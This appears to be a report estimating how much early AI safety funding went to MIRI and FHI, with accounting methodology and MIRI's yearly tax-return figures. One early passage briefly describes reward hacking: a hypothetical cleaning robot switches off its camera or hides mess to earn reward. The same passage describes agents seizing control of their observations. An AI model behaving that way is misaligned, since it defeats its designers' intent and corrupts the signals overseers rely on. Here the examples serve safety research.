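# How much early AI safety funding went to MIRI and FHI, 2010–2020

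## MIRI, FHI and the funders of early AI safety work

AI safety work is research whose authors or funders say it aims to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In the early 2010s, two small institutes did almost all of this research: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. By 2020, universities, companies and other charities were also doing it, and Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, was paying for much of the work.

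MIRI and FHI's combined share of each year's AI safety spending shows how concentrated the money was, and for how long. MIRI specialised in a branch of mathematics now known as agent foundations. At some point in the decade, funding for agent foundations was overtaken by funding for machine-learning safety, which works with the learning systems that mainstream AI researchers build.

### The two institutes

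MIRI began on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its founders, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, planned to build a safe superhuman AI themselves. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, they stated the institute's purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" on its Form 990, the annual return US charities file to report their finances. That wording lasted until 2006. According to the wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's mission gradually changed from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI.

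For years the institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and taught rationality. In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to stop using the word "Singularity" in its name. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January, though Timelines Wiki's overview dates the change to 2012, the year of the sale. The institute chose a bland name because researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or partisan. The rationality teaching had meanwhile moved to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, which left research as MIRI's only activity. The accounts for 2010 to 2012 should therefore include conferences and courses as well as research.

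Unlike MIRI, FHI studied AI as one subject among several. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years, and Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes its mission as the study of humanity's big-picture questions. The fullest history is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg worked at FHI and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. He says that FHI worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement in its early years. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, but its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

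FHI continued to work on other topics after AI became a signature one. At its peak, shortly before the pandemic, it had around 40 staff, including a biosafety team and people working on population ethics and the likelihood of extraterrestrial intelligence. Its Governance of AI Program, launched in 2017, grew into the largest team and left the university in 2021. According to FHI's closing statement, its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Because its work was so broad, only part of its spending can count as AI safety funding.

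### Agent foundations, machine-learning safety and AI strategy

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what it means for an agent to reason, decide and refer to itself correctly. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the web page that introduces its research agenda, describes the aim as developing basic concepts and theory that engineers could later use to build beneficial systems. The work began before it had this name. According to a July 2016 note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI gave the agenda its present title to distinguish it from another agenda it planned to pursue in parallel.

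A good example is naturalized induction, a problem described in Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff formalised the task of a program that predicts what it will observe next. In each turn, the program receives one bit from its environment and must predict the bits that follow. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones, and its score depends on how well it predicts. This specification is complete, but it places the program outside its environment, connected to it only by the stream of bits. A real AI runs on a physical computer inside the world it is trying to predict, so only environments that contain the program could be the true one. The open problems Soares and Fallenstein posed are how to identify those environments,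 how to define simplicity among them, and how to score the program's predictions.

They argue for starting there because testing gives too little assurance for a system that may find plans its programmers never imagined. They cite a search algorithm meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. It instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, a solution that would never have turned up in a simulation without radio waves. They argue that knowing why a system will behave well outside the laboratory first requires an exact statement of the problem it is solving. Claude Shannon gave such a statement for chess when he described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves, although no machine could search the whole tree.

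Machine-learning safety research starts from existing systems. Its best-known early agenda is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper illustrates its five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward the robot whenever it sees no mess, it can earn the reward by cleaning, but also by switching off its camera or covering the mess with something it cannot see through. The paper calls it reward hacking when the robot satisfies the objective as written but defeats its designers' intent. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiment, and they thought that talk of superintelligent agents, though popular, tended to produce imprecise speculation.

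The contrast is only partial. Soares and Fallenstein describe nearly the same failure when they observe that an agent maximising a reward computed from its observations is likely to seize control of those observations. The disagreement is over method and over whether lessons from present systems will apply to much more capable ones.

AI strategy, FHI's main AI work in the early years, is non-technical research on how advanced AI may arrive and how institutions should respond. It is non-technical in that it does not involve designing AI systems, though it can be quite mathematical. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so caution slows a team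 down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in a rival's place is worth $se$, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. Against this, the team would have won one race in $n$ anyway, and it now wins those less safely, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Gain and cost balance at

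$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if the fraction exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower $s$. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams settle at a safety level of one half and five teams at one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes matters worse. In the same two-team race their formulas put the chance of disaster at two in three once each team knows its own capability. The model is very simple, and nobody could read a real probability off it. Its use is to point at things a policymaker might change, such as the number of competitors or the hostility between them.

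The institutes do not match these categories exactly. Armstrong, at FHI, and three MIRI researchers wrote a paper on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its operators correct it. Others at FHI worked on human-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Classifying all of MIRI's work as agent foundations and all of FHI's as AI strategy is a convenient approximation that becomes less accurate towards the end of the decade, as MIRI also took up other directions.

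### Who paid

Private donors kept MIRI running from the beginning. The first prominent one was Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal. In the winter of 2005–06 he led a fundraising challenge that matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, and according to Timelines Wiki he gave in the field until about 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, was the other main early donor. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists both (Thiel through his foundation) among contributors of at least $500,000, along with people who made money in cryptocurrency, such as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The list gives no individual amounts and few dates, so it doesn't show how much MIRI depended on any of them in a particular year.

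From 2017, Tallinn funded a grants programme at a charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). The programme later moved to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI also lists BERI as a large contributor in its own right, so adding donors' gifts to intermediaries' grants could easily count the same dollars twice.

According to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, the largest gift in the university's history to that point, and a small portion of it created FHI. The money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which renewed its support in 2011 with a programme on future technology. FHI also received public research money from Europe, first for an EU project on human enhancement in 2006–08 and later through a European Research Council grant for work on decisions under extreme uncertainty. The reinsurance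 company Amlin paid for a study of systemic risk in its industry. None of these three grants was for AI safety. Sandberg reproduces a complaint from the early years that, without unrestricted gifts, the institute had to chase academic grants and do less relevant work to earn them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that Tallinn co-founded in 2014, made its first round of AI safety grants in 2015, and researchers at FHI were among the recipients. Elon Musk backed OpenAI around this time and, according to Timelines Wiki, was one of the field's key funders after 2013.

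Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the last of these funders to arrive but was soon giving more than the rest. Working in partnership with the foundation Good Ventures, it made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and considerably increased its giving from then on. Sandberg calls it ultimately FHI's most important funder, and MIRI counts it among its largest contributors. Early funding was concentrated in that a handful of donors supported two recipients, whereas in later years there were many recipients, a large number of whom relied on Open Philanthropy.

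### Why the shares matter

People who ask about these shares usually want to know who shaped the field's ideas. If two institutes received nearly all the money, then the tastes of perhaps a few dozen people determined which problems were named and written about, and later researchers inherited those choices. Sandberg gives this view some support, crediting FHI with formalising two theses that became standard in the field: that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and that very different goals can lead an AI to the same dangerous behaviour. In a wider complaint about the field, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, leaving behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths.

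Money is only one way to set a field's agenda. Inexpensive activities such as blogging barely show up in a budget but may work as well. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study of how the community's ideas developed and spread, examines online community-building, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Online community-building closely matches what the two institutes did. FHI helped to start the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and Yudkowsky's posts there became the starting point for LessWrong, the forum where much of the later discussion took place.

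*A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of funding and research across the field, finds money and attention "systematically out of sync". Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, drew about 37 times the scientific attention that its grants would predict, while in AI governance funding outpaced publications. The data extend well past 2020, so the ratio may not apply to 2012. Still, they make it hard to treat a share of funding as a share of influence. A high share for MIRI and FHI would show that they had the opportunity to set the agenda, but showing that they did so would require evidence from the research itself.

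Sebastian Farquhar published an estimate of the field's funding in 2017, and three kinds of records can be used to check or extend it. Grant databases, especially Open Philanthropy's, list what a funder committed, to whom and when. The institutes' own accounts show what they received and used. MIRI has Forms 990 and an independent accountant's report for each year from 2012. FHI, as a unit of a British university, did not file such returns, so its accounts come from reports such as Sandberg's. The annual charity comparisons, a series of LessWrong posts that began in 2016, review the year's research and compare the organisations for prospective donors.

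## Deciding what money to count

Grant databases record money promised and accounts record money spent, so their totals for the same year can be very different. Anyone calculating MIRI and FHI's share has to decide which to use and make several other choices, some of which barely affect the answer while others could halve it.

### The formula

The combined share in year $t$ is

$$S_t = \frac{M_t + a_t F_t}{T_t}$$

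where $M$ is MIRI's spending, $F$ is FHI's spending, $a$ is the fraction of FHI's work that concerns AI, and $T$ is all AI safety spending, including that of MIRI and FHI.

In an invented example, Institute A spends $1 million in a year, all of it on AI safety. Institute B also spends $1 million, half of it on AI safety. Group C wins a three-year award of $3 million for AI safety work and spends $1 million of it in the first year. Nobody else works on the subject. A and B together account for $1.5 million of the $2.5 million spent on AI safety that year, or 60%. Counting C's whole award in the first year raises the total to $4.5 million and lowers their share to 33%. Counting only what C spent, but including B's whole budget, gives them $2 million out of $3 million, or 67%.

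The fraction $a$ is the least certain number in the numerator. It also affects the denominator, since $T$ contains $aF$, and it is easy to forget this. If a critic persuades us that all of B's work was about AI, raising the numerator to $2 million while leaving the total at $2.5 million gives 80%, which is wrong. Writing $O$ for everyone else's spending, so that $T = M + aF + O$, the effect of a small change in $a$ is

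$$\frac{dS}{da} = \frac{F \times O}{T^2} = \frac{F}{T}(1 - S).$$

The factor $1 - S$ reduces the effect of errors in $a$ on the share. In the example, the share stays between 56% and 64% for any $a$ from 0.25 to 0.75. If the two institutes do all the work in the field, their share is 100% whatever $a$ is. Errors in $a$ also matter little when FHI's budget is small compared with the total. They matter most when the share is near one half, at least if the ratio of FHI's budget to MIRI's stays the same.

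The usual error in $T$ is to leave out someone's spending, which makes the institutes' share look too high. If the missing spending equals a tenth of the total already counted, a calculated share of 90% should be about 82%, and one of 20% should be about 18%. In percentage points, an incomplete list of other organisations therefore distorts the early years most, when the institutes' share was highest and small projects were most poorly recorded.

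### Awards and spending

Statisticians who measure national research budgets have argued for decades over whether to count awards or spending. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for research statistics, strongly recommends asking the organisations that do the research what they spent, because they are best placed to know how much money went on research and in which year they did the work.

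The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), a later chapter of the manual, makes the case for using funders' figures instead. These figures are available sooner, and they show what the money was for, which the researchers can't always report. The second advantage matters here because whether a project counts as AI safety work depends on what its authors or funders say it is for. Awards are also the natural measure of a funder's decisions. For example, the date of Open Philanthropy's first large award is a better sign of when it began to take AI risk seriously than the date a university finished spending the money.

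Counting awards can give a sound total for a long period but misleading shares for the years within it. In the invented example, C's award all falls in the first year, so C counts for nothing in the second and third. If all three budgets stay the same, A and B's share jumps from 33% in the first year to 100% in the second, even though the same people are doing the same work. Over the three years together, their share is 60% by either method.

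Funding can also be counted when the money arrives, between award and spending. ONE's *The Climate Finance Files Methodology*, the guide to a climate finance dataset, strongly favours disbursements, the sums paid out, over commitments. But a recipient may keep a gift in the bank. The OECD dates a gift for research to the period in which the recipient spends it, which may be several years after it arrived. Applying the OECD's rule to MIRI means using the expenses on its Form 990 rather than the revenue, which could be far higher in a good fundraising year.

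Many university groups publish no accounts for a single project, so anyone estimating their spending has to start from the award and guess when it was spent. Farquhar did this for the grants that FLI awarded in 2015, in an estimate written for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). He assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remainder later, partly because money takes months to pass through a university's administration. This schedule is bound to be wrong for some grants, but it should be more accurate than counting all the money in 2015.

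### Which work counts

FHI's whole budget is too broad a measure because it includes work on biosafety and population ethics, which no reasonable definition would count as AI safety. Counting all of it would avoid having to judge which research qualifies, and one can argue that FHI's general work contributed to its work on AI, as happened with *Superintelligence*.

For budgets that mix research with other things, the OECD suggests working out a coefficient, the proportion to count, and publishing it so that others can check and update it. The coefficient may differ between institutions. ONE more crudely counts the full value of projects whose principal focus is climate change and 40% of those with a significant climate focus. A fixed percentage treats everyone alike and leaves less room for wishful estimates. But FHI's interest in AI grew over the decade, so the fraction $a$ has to vary by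 year to avoid overstating its early AI work or understating the later work. The fraction should apply to rent and administration as well as salaries, since the OECD also divides overheads between research and other activities.

MIRI raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The formula counts all of its spending, which until 2012 included running the Singularity Summit and teaching rationality. Excluding that spending would lower $M$ and $T$ by the same amount, so the share would change little in years when MIRI and FHI accounted for nearly all the spending.

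Company spending is harder to decide on. If it is left out, every remaining figure can come from accounts or a grant record, but a researcher who moves from MIRI to DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google, and continues doing safety research disappears from the total. I can't see a good reason for that in a measure of *all* AI safety spending, so I need a way to estimate what companies spend on safety researchers when they publish no budget for them.

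One option is to estimate what the researchers actually cost. The OECD includes bonuses, stock options, pension contributions and payroll taxes in staff costs, but only for people who contribute directly to the research, and it warns against assuming that everyone in a research unit spends all their time on research. The estimate would also need to include equipment and a share of the overheads. The alternative is to price each researcher at a charity's rates, which measures effort better. As CEA's estimate points out, someone who leaves a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI may cost about ten times as much, but that doesn't mean they do ten times as much research.

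A and B's share depends a good deal on the cost assigned to each company researcher. Adding five company researchers to the invented example at $300,000 each, the figure in CEA's estimate, lowers the share from 60% to 38%. At half that cost, it falls to 46%. The main calculation should use actual cost because this report measures money, but a falling share may then partly reflect higher salaries.

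Academic work on verification and robustness is the most contentious case. Verification means proving that a system stays within stated limits, and robustness research tries to keep systems reliable when their inputs are unusual or tampered with. Both could help make advanced AI safe, but many of the people doing this work had nearer-term reasons for it. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, excludes any paper that would probably have existed without concern about such systems, because its compilers thought there were far too many merely relevant papers to include them all.

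A machine-learning researcher objected in the comments that the catalogue had a fairly full list of DeepMind's robustness papers but left out early university papers on verifying neural networks, even though some of DeepMind's work followed up one of them. The researcher thought that judging papers by their motivation encouraged the compilers to rely on an organisation's brand, and that they would have accepted the same verification work from MIRI. Riedel answered that being consistent would mean dropping most of the DeepMind papers as well.

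The objection is fair as a point about research, but calculating a share of funding requires a total that someone can add up. Counting all useful work would include a large part of computer science, and the two institutes would then have a tiny share in every year, even when hardly anyone else was deliberately working on existential risk from AI. Requiring a stated aim gives a smaller total that outsiders can check. But it awkwardly counts a robustness project that FLI funded as AI safety work and excludes an identical one funded by an ordinary science grant if nobody mentioned catastrophic risk. It also misses researchers who kept quiet because their colleagues would have found the subject too strange, a group that Riedel and Deibel specifically wanted to include.

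### Regrants and double counting

A regrant passes from one funder through a second organization to the group that does the work. Suppose that C's $1 million in the invented example came from a foundation through a grant-making charity. Counting both grants raises C's total to $2 million, though it did only $1 million of research, and lowers A and B's share from 60% to 43%. Counting C's own spending as well raises C's total to $3 million and lowers A and B's share to 33%.

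Counting money only where the work happens prevents this. The foundation and the charity then contribute nothing to $T$, and C contributes $1 million. The OECD likewise tells organisations to leave "pass-through funds", the money they receive and hand on, out of their research totals.

SAIRC, a centre for research on AI strategy, is one such case from early AI safety. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded it through FLI. CEA's estimate lists SAIRC under FHI, as the rule requires, but Farquhar warns that with so much regranting he may have missed some duplicates. Grant records are still useful for tracing such chains. Policy Cures Research, which surveys funding for research on neglected diseases, asks intermediaries for a label that links the money they receive with the money they pass on. No one collected such labels for AI safety, so grants have to be matched by name, date and amount.

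The count also excludes grant-makers' running costs, such as the salaries of Open Philanthropy staff who found and assessed projects. Their judgement may have been valuable, but the OECD does not count raising or distributing research money as research. The cost of an outside contractor counts towards MIRI's figure if MIRI directs the work as part of its own project. If MIRI commissions a separate piece of research from another organisation, the cost counts towards that organisation's figure, not MIRI's.

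### Years, currencies and inflation

MIRI's financial year is the calendar year, but Oxford's runs from August to July. Policy Cures Research assigns each financial year to the calendar year that contains most of it, which would put Oxford's 2014–15 accounts under 2015. This method is simple and works well for a steady budget, but it can be inaccurate for a growing one. If an institute spent $600,000 in 2014–15 and $1.2 million in 2015–16, this method would give $600,000 for 2015, while counting seven months of the first year and five of the second would give $850,000. Dividing by months assumes even spending, which is reasonable when most of the money goes to salaries.

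FHI's accounts are in pounds. Its share of dollars spent should be calculated using the average exchange rate for each year, which suits spending better than the rate on a single day, such as the date of a grant. The choice of rate can make a large difference, since £1 million is $1.6 million at a rate of 1.60 but $1.3 million at 1.30. A single rate for the whole decade would stop a fall in sterling from looking like a cut in FHI's research, but it would not reflect what the pounds were worth at the time.

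Correcting for inflation doesn't change the share, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same number. (The cancellation is only approximate if one corrects British and American spending with country-specific price indices, like those Policy Cures Research uses.) Inflation does affect comparisons of amounts between years. Grilo's *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022) restates the funder's grants in 2020 dollars and puts average inflation from 2010 to 2020 at 1.75% a year. At that rate, $1 million in 2010 was worth about $1.19 million in 2020 dollars, a small increase compared with the growth of the field.

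### The adopted rules

The main series uses spending in current US dollars, by calendar year, and counts each sum once, under the organisation that did the work. It splits Oxford's financial years between calendar years by month and converts pounds to dollars at the average rate for the year. Where only an award is known, the series spreads the sum evenly over the award's stated term unless there is evidence of a different schedule. If an award has no stated term, the full sum is counted in the year it was announced. Constant 2020 dollars are used only to compare amounts across years.

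The high and low variants change the choices on which reasonable people could differ most.

| Choice | Main series | High variant | Low variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI's AI fraction, $a$ | Best estimate for each year | 1, so FHI's whole budget counts | Lowest fraction the evidence supports |
| MIRI's conferences and courses | Included | Included | Left out where the accounts separate them |
| Company researchers | Time spent on safety, at estimated full cost | Left out | Highest plausible headcount and cost |
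| Verification and robustness | Only with a stated aim of reducing catastrophic risk | Same as main | Also other such work by organisations with a safety programme |

Each variant combines all the choices that push the share in one direction, so the true share is unlikely to be at either end of the range. The range excludes counting awards in full in the year they were made, because that lowers the share in the year of a large award and raises it in later years.

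## What MIRI spent, 2010 to 2020

MIRI spent $27.5 million from 2010 to 2020, half of it in 2019 and 2020, according to its Forms 990. The figures for individual years are easy to misread, because in some years MIRI took in more than twice what it spent, and before 2013 much of its spending went on things other than research.

### How to read a Form 990

Revenue on a Form 990 covers gifts, fees, interest and any profit or loss on assets the charity sold during the year. Expenses are the year's running costs. Net assets are what the charity owned on the last day of the year, minus what it owed.

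Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an online copy of the return for 2018, lists revenue of $5,708,399 and expenses of $3,660,550, a surplus of $2,047,849. Net assets grew by $1,258,960, which is $788,889 less than the surplus. The reconciliation with the audited accounts lists that difference as negative revenue that the form leaves out. It was probably a fall in the value of investments MIRI still held, since the form counts such losses in revenue only when the charity sells the investments. The expenses on MIRI's returns match the accountants' figure to the dollar in both 2014 and 2018, though MIRI says its accountants only reviewed the accounts up to 2015, a lighter check than the audits it has had since.

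The form also divides expenses between programmes, management and fundraising. Programmes accounted for 72% of expenses in 2018 but only 44% in 2014. Total expenses are a better measure of what the work cost than programme expenses, because researchers need offices and MIRI put nearly all its rent under management in both years. In 2014 it also put $107,971 of legal fees under management.

Expenses still differ slightly from the cash MIRI paid out. By the end of 2018, MIRI had spent $256,804 fitting out rented offices, which the form spreads over several years as depreciation.

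### The yearly figures

The series below comes from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of charity tax returns.

| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $439,831 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 |
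| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 | $2,256,838 |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 | $3,103,359 |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 | $7,646,931 |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | $5,708,399 | $3,660,550 | $8,905,891 |
| 2019 | $4,548,281 | $4,756,765 | $6,050,067 | $8,620,818 |
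| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $7,839,756 | $7,715,556 | $9,558,726 |

Spending grew twelvefold over the decade, or about tenfold after inflation. It more than doubled between 2013 and 2015, when MIRI was hiring its first group of researchers. MIRI reported in its review of 2014 that it had gone from one full-time technical researcher to four since the start of that year. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* counts seven research fellows at the end of 2016.

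The larger rise came after 2017. In its year-end fundraising appeal, MIRI (2018) said it was trying to recruit from a much wider pool of engineers and computer scientists. Its returns list 8 employees for 2014 and 26 for 2018. Some of the new staff were also highly paid by MIRI's standards. In 2019 its best-paid employee earned $428,513, more than three times the executive director's salary.

### Budgets and early estimates

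Because tax returns appear late (MIRI filed its 2018 return in November 2019), anyone who wanted a figure sooner had to use a budget or an estimate. The 2016 estimate in the next table is the budget AI Impacts reported, and MIRI gave the other informal figures for the annual charity comparisons.

| Year | Budget a year ahead | Later estimate | Form 990 expenses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | – | $1.75m | $1.76m |
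| 2017 | – | $1.9m | $2.12m |
| 2018 | – | $3.75m | $3.66m |
| 2019 | $4.8m | $6.0m | $6.05m |
| 2020 | $6.8m | $7.5m | $7.72m |

The estimates are good enough for most purposes. Four of the five are within 3% of the figure on the return, and rounding or late bills could account for the differences. The exception is 2017, when MIRI spent about $220,000 more than the $1.9 million it had estimated in December. Late bills may explain part of that gap too, especially if spending was already speeding up, but it is large for an estimate made so near the end of the year.

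MIRI's budgets were a much worse guide to its spending. At the end of 2017 it was aiming to spend $3.5 million in 2019. A year later its budget for 2019 was $4.8 million, and it ended up spending $6.05 million. Faster hiring probably explains more of the gap than the possible office purchase that the budget excluded. Pay for staff other than executives rose from $1.61 million in 2018 to $2.80 million in 2019, whereas buying a building adds to a charity's assets and hardly affects its expenses at first. MIRI also exceeded its budget in 2020, when it paid for places outside Berkeley where its researchers could live and work together during the pandemic.

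A projected budget is a poor substitute for a tax return when an organisation is growing quickly. Using MIRI's $4.8 million budget for 2019 would understate its spending that year by a fifth.

### Traps in the early accounts

A theft in 2009 makes the institute look poorer at the start of the decade but has no direct effect on its spending from 2010 onwards. According to *SIAI—An Examination*, a 2011 LessWrong post by a reader with no connection to the institute, the institute reported losing $118,803 to the theft and was trying to recover the money through the courts. Its 2010 return implies that it started that year with net assets of about $170,000. Without the theft it would have had about $288,000, so it lost roughly two fifths of its reserves. The 2014 return includes $14,316 that MIRI recovered in a settlement and added to net assets without counting it as revenue, but nothing on the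 return connects the settlement to the theft.

MIRI's returns show $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, together a fifth of its revenue over the two years. Some of this probably came from the sale of the Singularity Summit, which the buyer, Singularity University (2012), announced on 6 December 2012. ProPublica's figures do not identify the assets, though, and MIRI may also have sold investments. Either way, this income does not recur, so it distorts MIRI's revenue for those years.

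Expenses fell by 47% in 2013, from $1,314,099 to $702,093, because MIRI had just given up the Summit and the rationality courses. Salaries and wages account for only about a fifth of the drop. A chart of spending across the whole field will therefore show a fall in 2013 even if nobody did less research.

In 2014 MIRI switched from cash accounting, which records money when it comes in or goes out, to accrual accounting, which records income when the organisation earns it and costs when it incurs them. The change required an adjustment of $663,840, which tax rules made MIRI spread over four years. Siviq's copy of the 2014 return lists the three remaining instalments, worth $497,880, as a liability. They account for most of the rise in MIRI's liabilities that year, from $8,594 to $530,609, which could be mistaken for borrowing if only the totals were visible. Siviq automatically rated MIRI as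 carrying more debt relative to its assets than 60% of similar charities.

The change had little effect on expenses. A December 2013 bill that MIRI paid in January 2014 could be missing from both years' totals, since the old method would count it in 2014 and the new one in 2013. But MIRI's unpaid bills and accrued costs at the end of 2014 came to only $24,084. If they were similar a year earlier, the error is around 3% of a year's spending.

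MIRI's 2014 expenses also include a $20,000 grant to the Center for Applied Rationality. The combined share counts money where the work happens, so a strict calculation would subtract this grant, lowering MIRI's 2014 figure by 2%.

### Research and events before 2013

The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) describes its first 12 years as "largely focused on movement-building", through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. That suggests that research took less than half of the money spent in 2010–2012, but ProPublica's summary doesn't divide the spending by activity. Charities are supposed to describe their programmes and what they cost on the form, but in 2014 MIRI gave a single figure for research and outreach.

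Better evidence comes from an interview with GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, in which the institute said it spent around $500,000 a year. Its visiting fellows programme, which gave people room and board and paid some of them a stipend, cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. Four full-time salaries came to another $226,000. The institute also said that the Summit made a slight profit.

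The 2010 return shows expenses of $644,669, well above $500,000. But it also shows $158,891 in programme income, which comes from fees and sales rather than gifts. Subtracting that income from expenses leaves $485,778. The institute probably left the Summit out of its answer because the event paid for itself.

If so, programme income is a rough guide to what the Summit cost. It equalled 25% of expenses in 2010, 30% in 2011 and 22% in 2012. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* puts regular attendance at over 800, which makes the 2011 income at most about $350 per attendee, a believable price for a conference ticket. But some of the income may have been fees for rationality courses, and MIRI may have recorded sponsors' payments as contributions instead.

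One can estimate MIRI's research spending in 2010 by adding the salaries of Yudkowsky ($80,000) and Anna Salamon ($36,000) to half the cost of the fellows programme. This gives $206,000, or 32% of that year's spending. The share is 18% without the fellows programme and 46% with its full cost. Including a share of the overheads would raise these figures, while excluding the time Yudkowsky spent writing for LessWrong would lower them.

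The drop in MIRI's spending in 2013 provides a rough check on research's share of spending in 2012. If everything MIRI spent in 2013 went to research, and it spent the same amount on research in 2012, then research was 53% of its 2012 spending. The true share must have been lower, because MIRI also paid for outreach and fundraising in 2013.

A reasonable central estimate for all three years is that one third of spending, a little under $1 million of the $2.9 million, went to research. The plausible range is about $0.5 million to $1.3 million. Perhaps another $700,000 went to the Summit, and the remaining $1.2 million or so went to courses, other outreach, management and fundraising.

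The main series counts all of MIRI's spending. The low variant subtracts programme income to exclude conferences and courses, leaving about $486,000 for 2010, $674,000 for 2011 and $1,019,000 for 2012. These figures still include a good deal of outreach, as well as any course costs above what the courses earned.

### Who paid

MIRI says it has had thousands of donors since 2000, but a few people provided much of the money. The best evidence for a single year is its review of 2014, when it raised $1,237,557. The Thiel Foundation gave about $250,000, including $100,000 to match other donors' gifts. Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans (MIRI's board chairman) and Rick Schwall together gave $200,000 for another matching campaign. Jed McCaleb, who developed the cryptocurrency Ripple, gave about $105,000. These five donors supplied at least 45% of the year's contributions.

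Smaller donors still mattered. Two matching campaigns and a one-day online fundraiser brought in roughly $410,000 that year, excluding matching funds and prizes. That was a third of all contributions, although some of the gifts may have been large.

McCaleb's first gift, in 2013, was about $525,000, or 39% of contributions that year. MIRI said the gift allowed the research programme to grow sooner than planned. Excluding McCaleb's money from both years, donations to MIRI rose slightly in 2014, although the total fell because the 2013 gift was so large.

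Cryptocurrency became far more important to MIRI's funding in 2017, when contributions rose from $2.3 million to $5.8 million. Timelines Wiki links several gifts to that year's high cryptocurrency prices, which had made the donors rich. MIRI's list of its largest donors includes an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2017 and another who gave in 2018 and 2021. Open Philanthropy was also giving by then, so cryptocurrency can't account for the whole increase.

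Most of this money seems to have reached MIRI as dollars. McCaleb's 2014 gift was in Ripple, and it must be the single gift of "miscellaneous securities", worth $104,822, on that year's return. If MIRI kept using that heading for cryptocurrency, it received only $189,003 in cryptocurrency in 2018, spread over 135 gifts. Searching the returns for donated cryptocurrency would therefore miss most of the money that came from cryptocurrency fortunes.

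### Revenue in windfall years

In 2013 MIRI's revenue was the highest in this series up to that point, but its spending fell by almost half, to its lowest level since 2010. Using revenue to measure activity would therefore wrongly suggest that MIRI's early activity peaked that year. MIRI saved more than $1 million in 2013 and had it available when it expanded over the next two years.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2017, when revenue rose by 152% and spending by 20%. Using revenue would make MIRI look nearly three times as large as it was. In 2019 revenue fell by 17% while spending rose by 65%, which MIRI could afford because it had saved $5.9 million over the previous two years. In November 2018 it estimated that it had about a year and a half of reserves, and its net assets at the end of that year equaled almost exactly a year and a half of spending at the 2019 rate.

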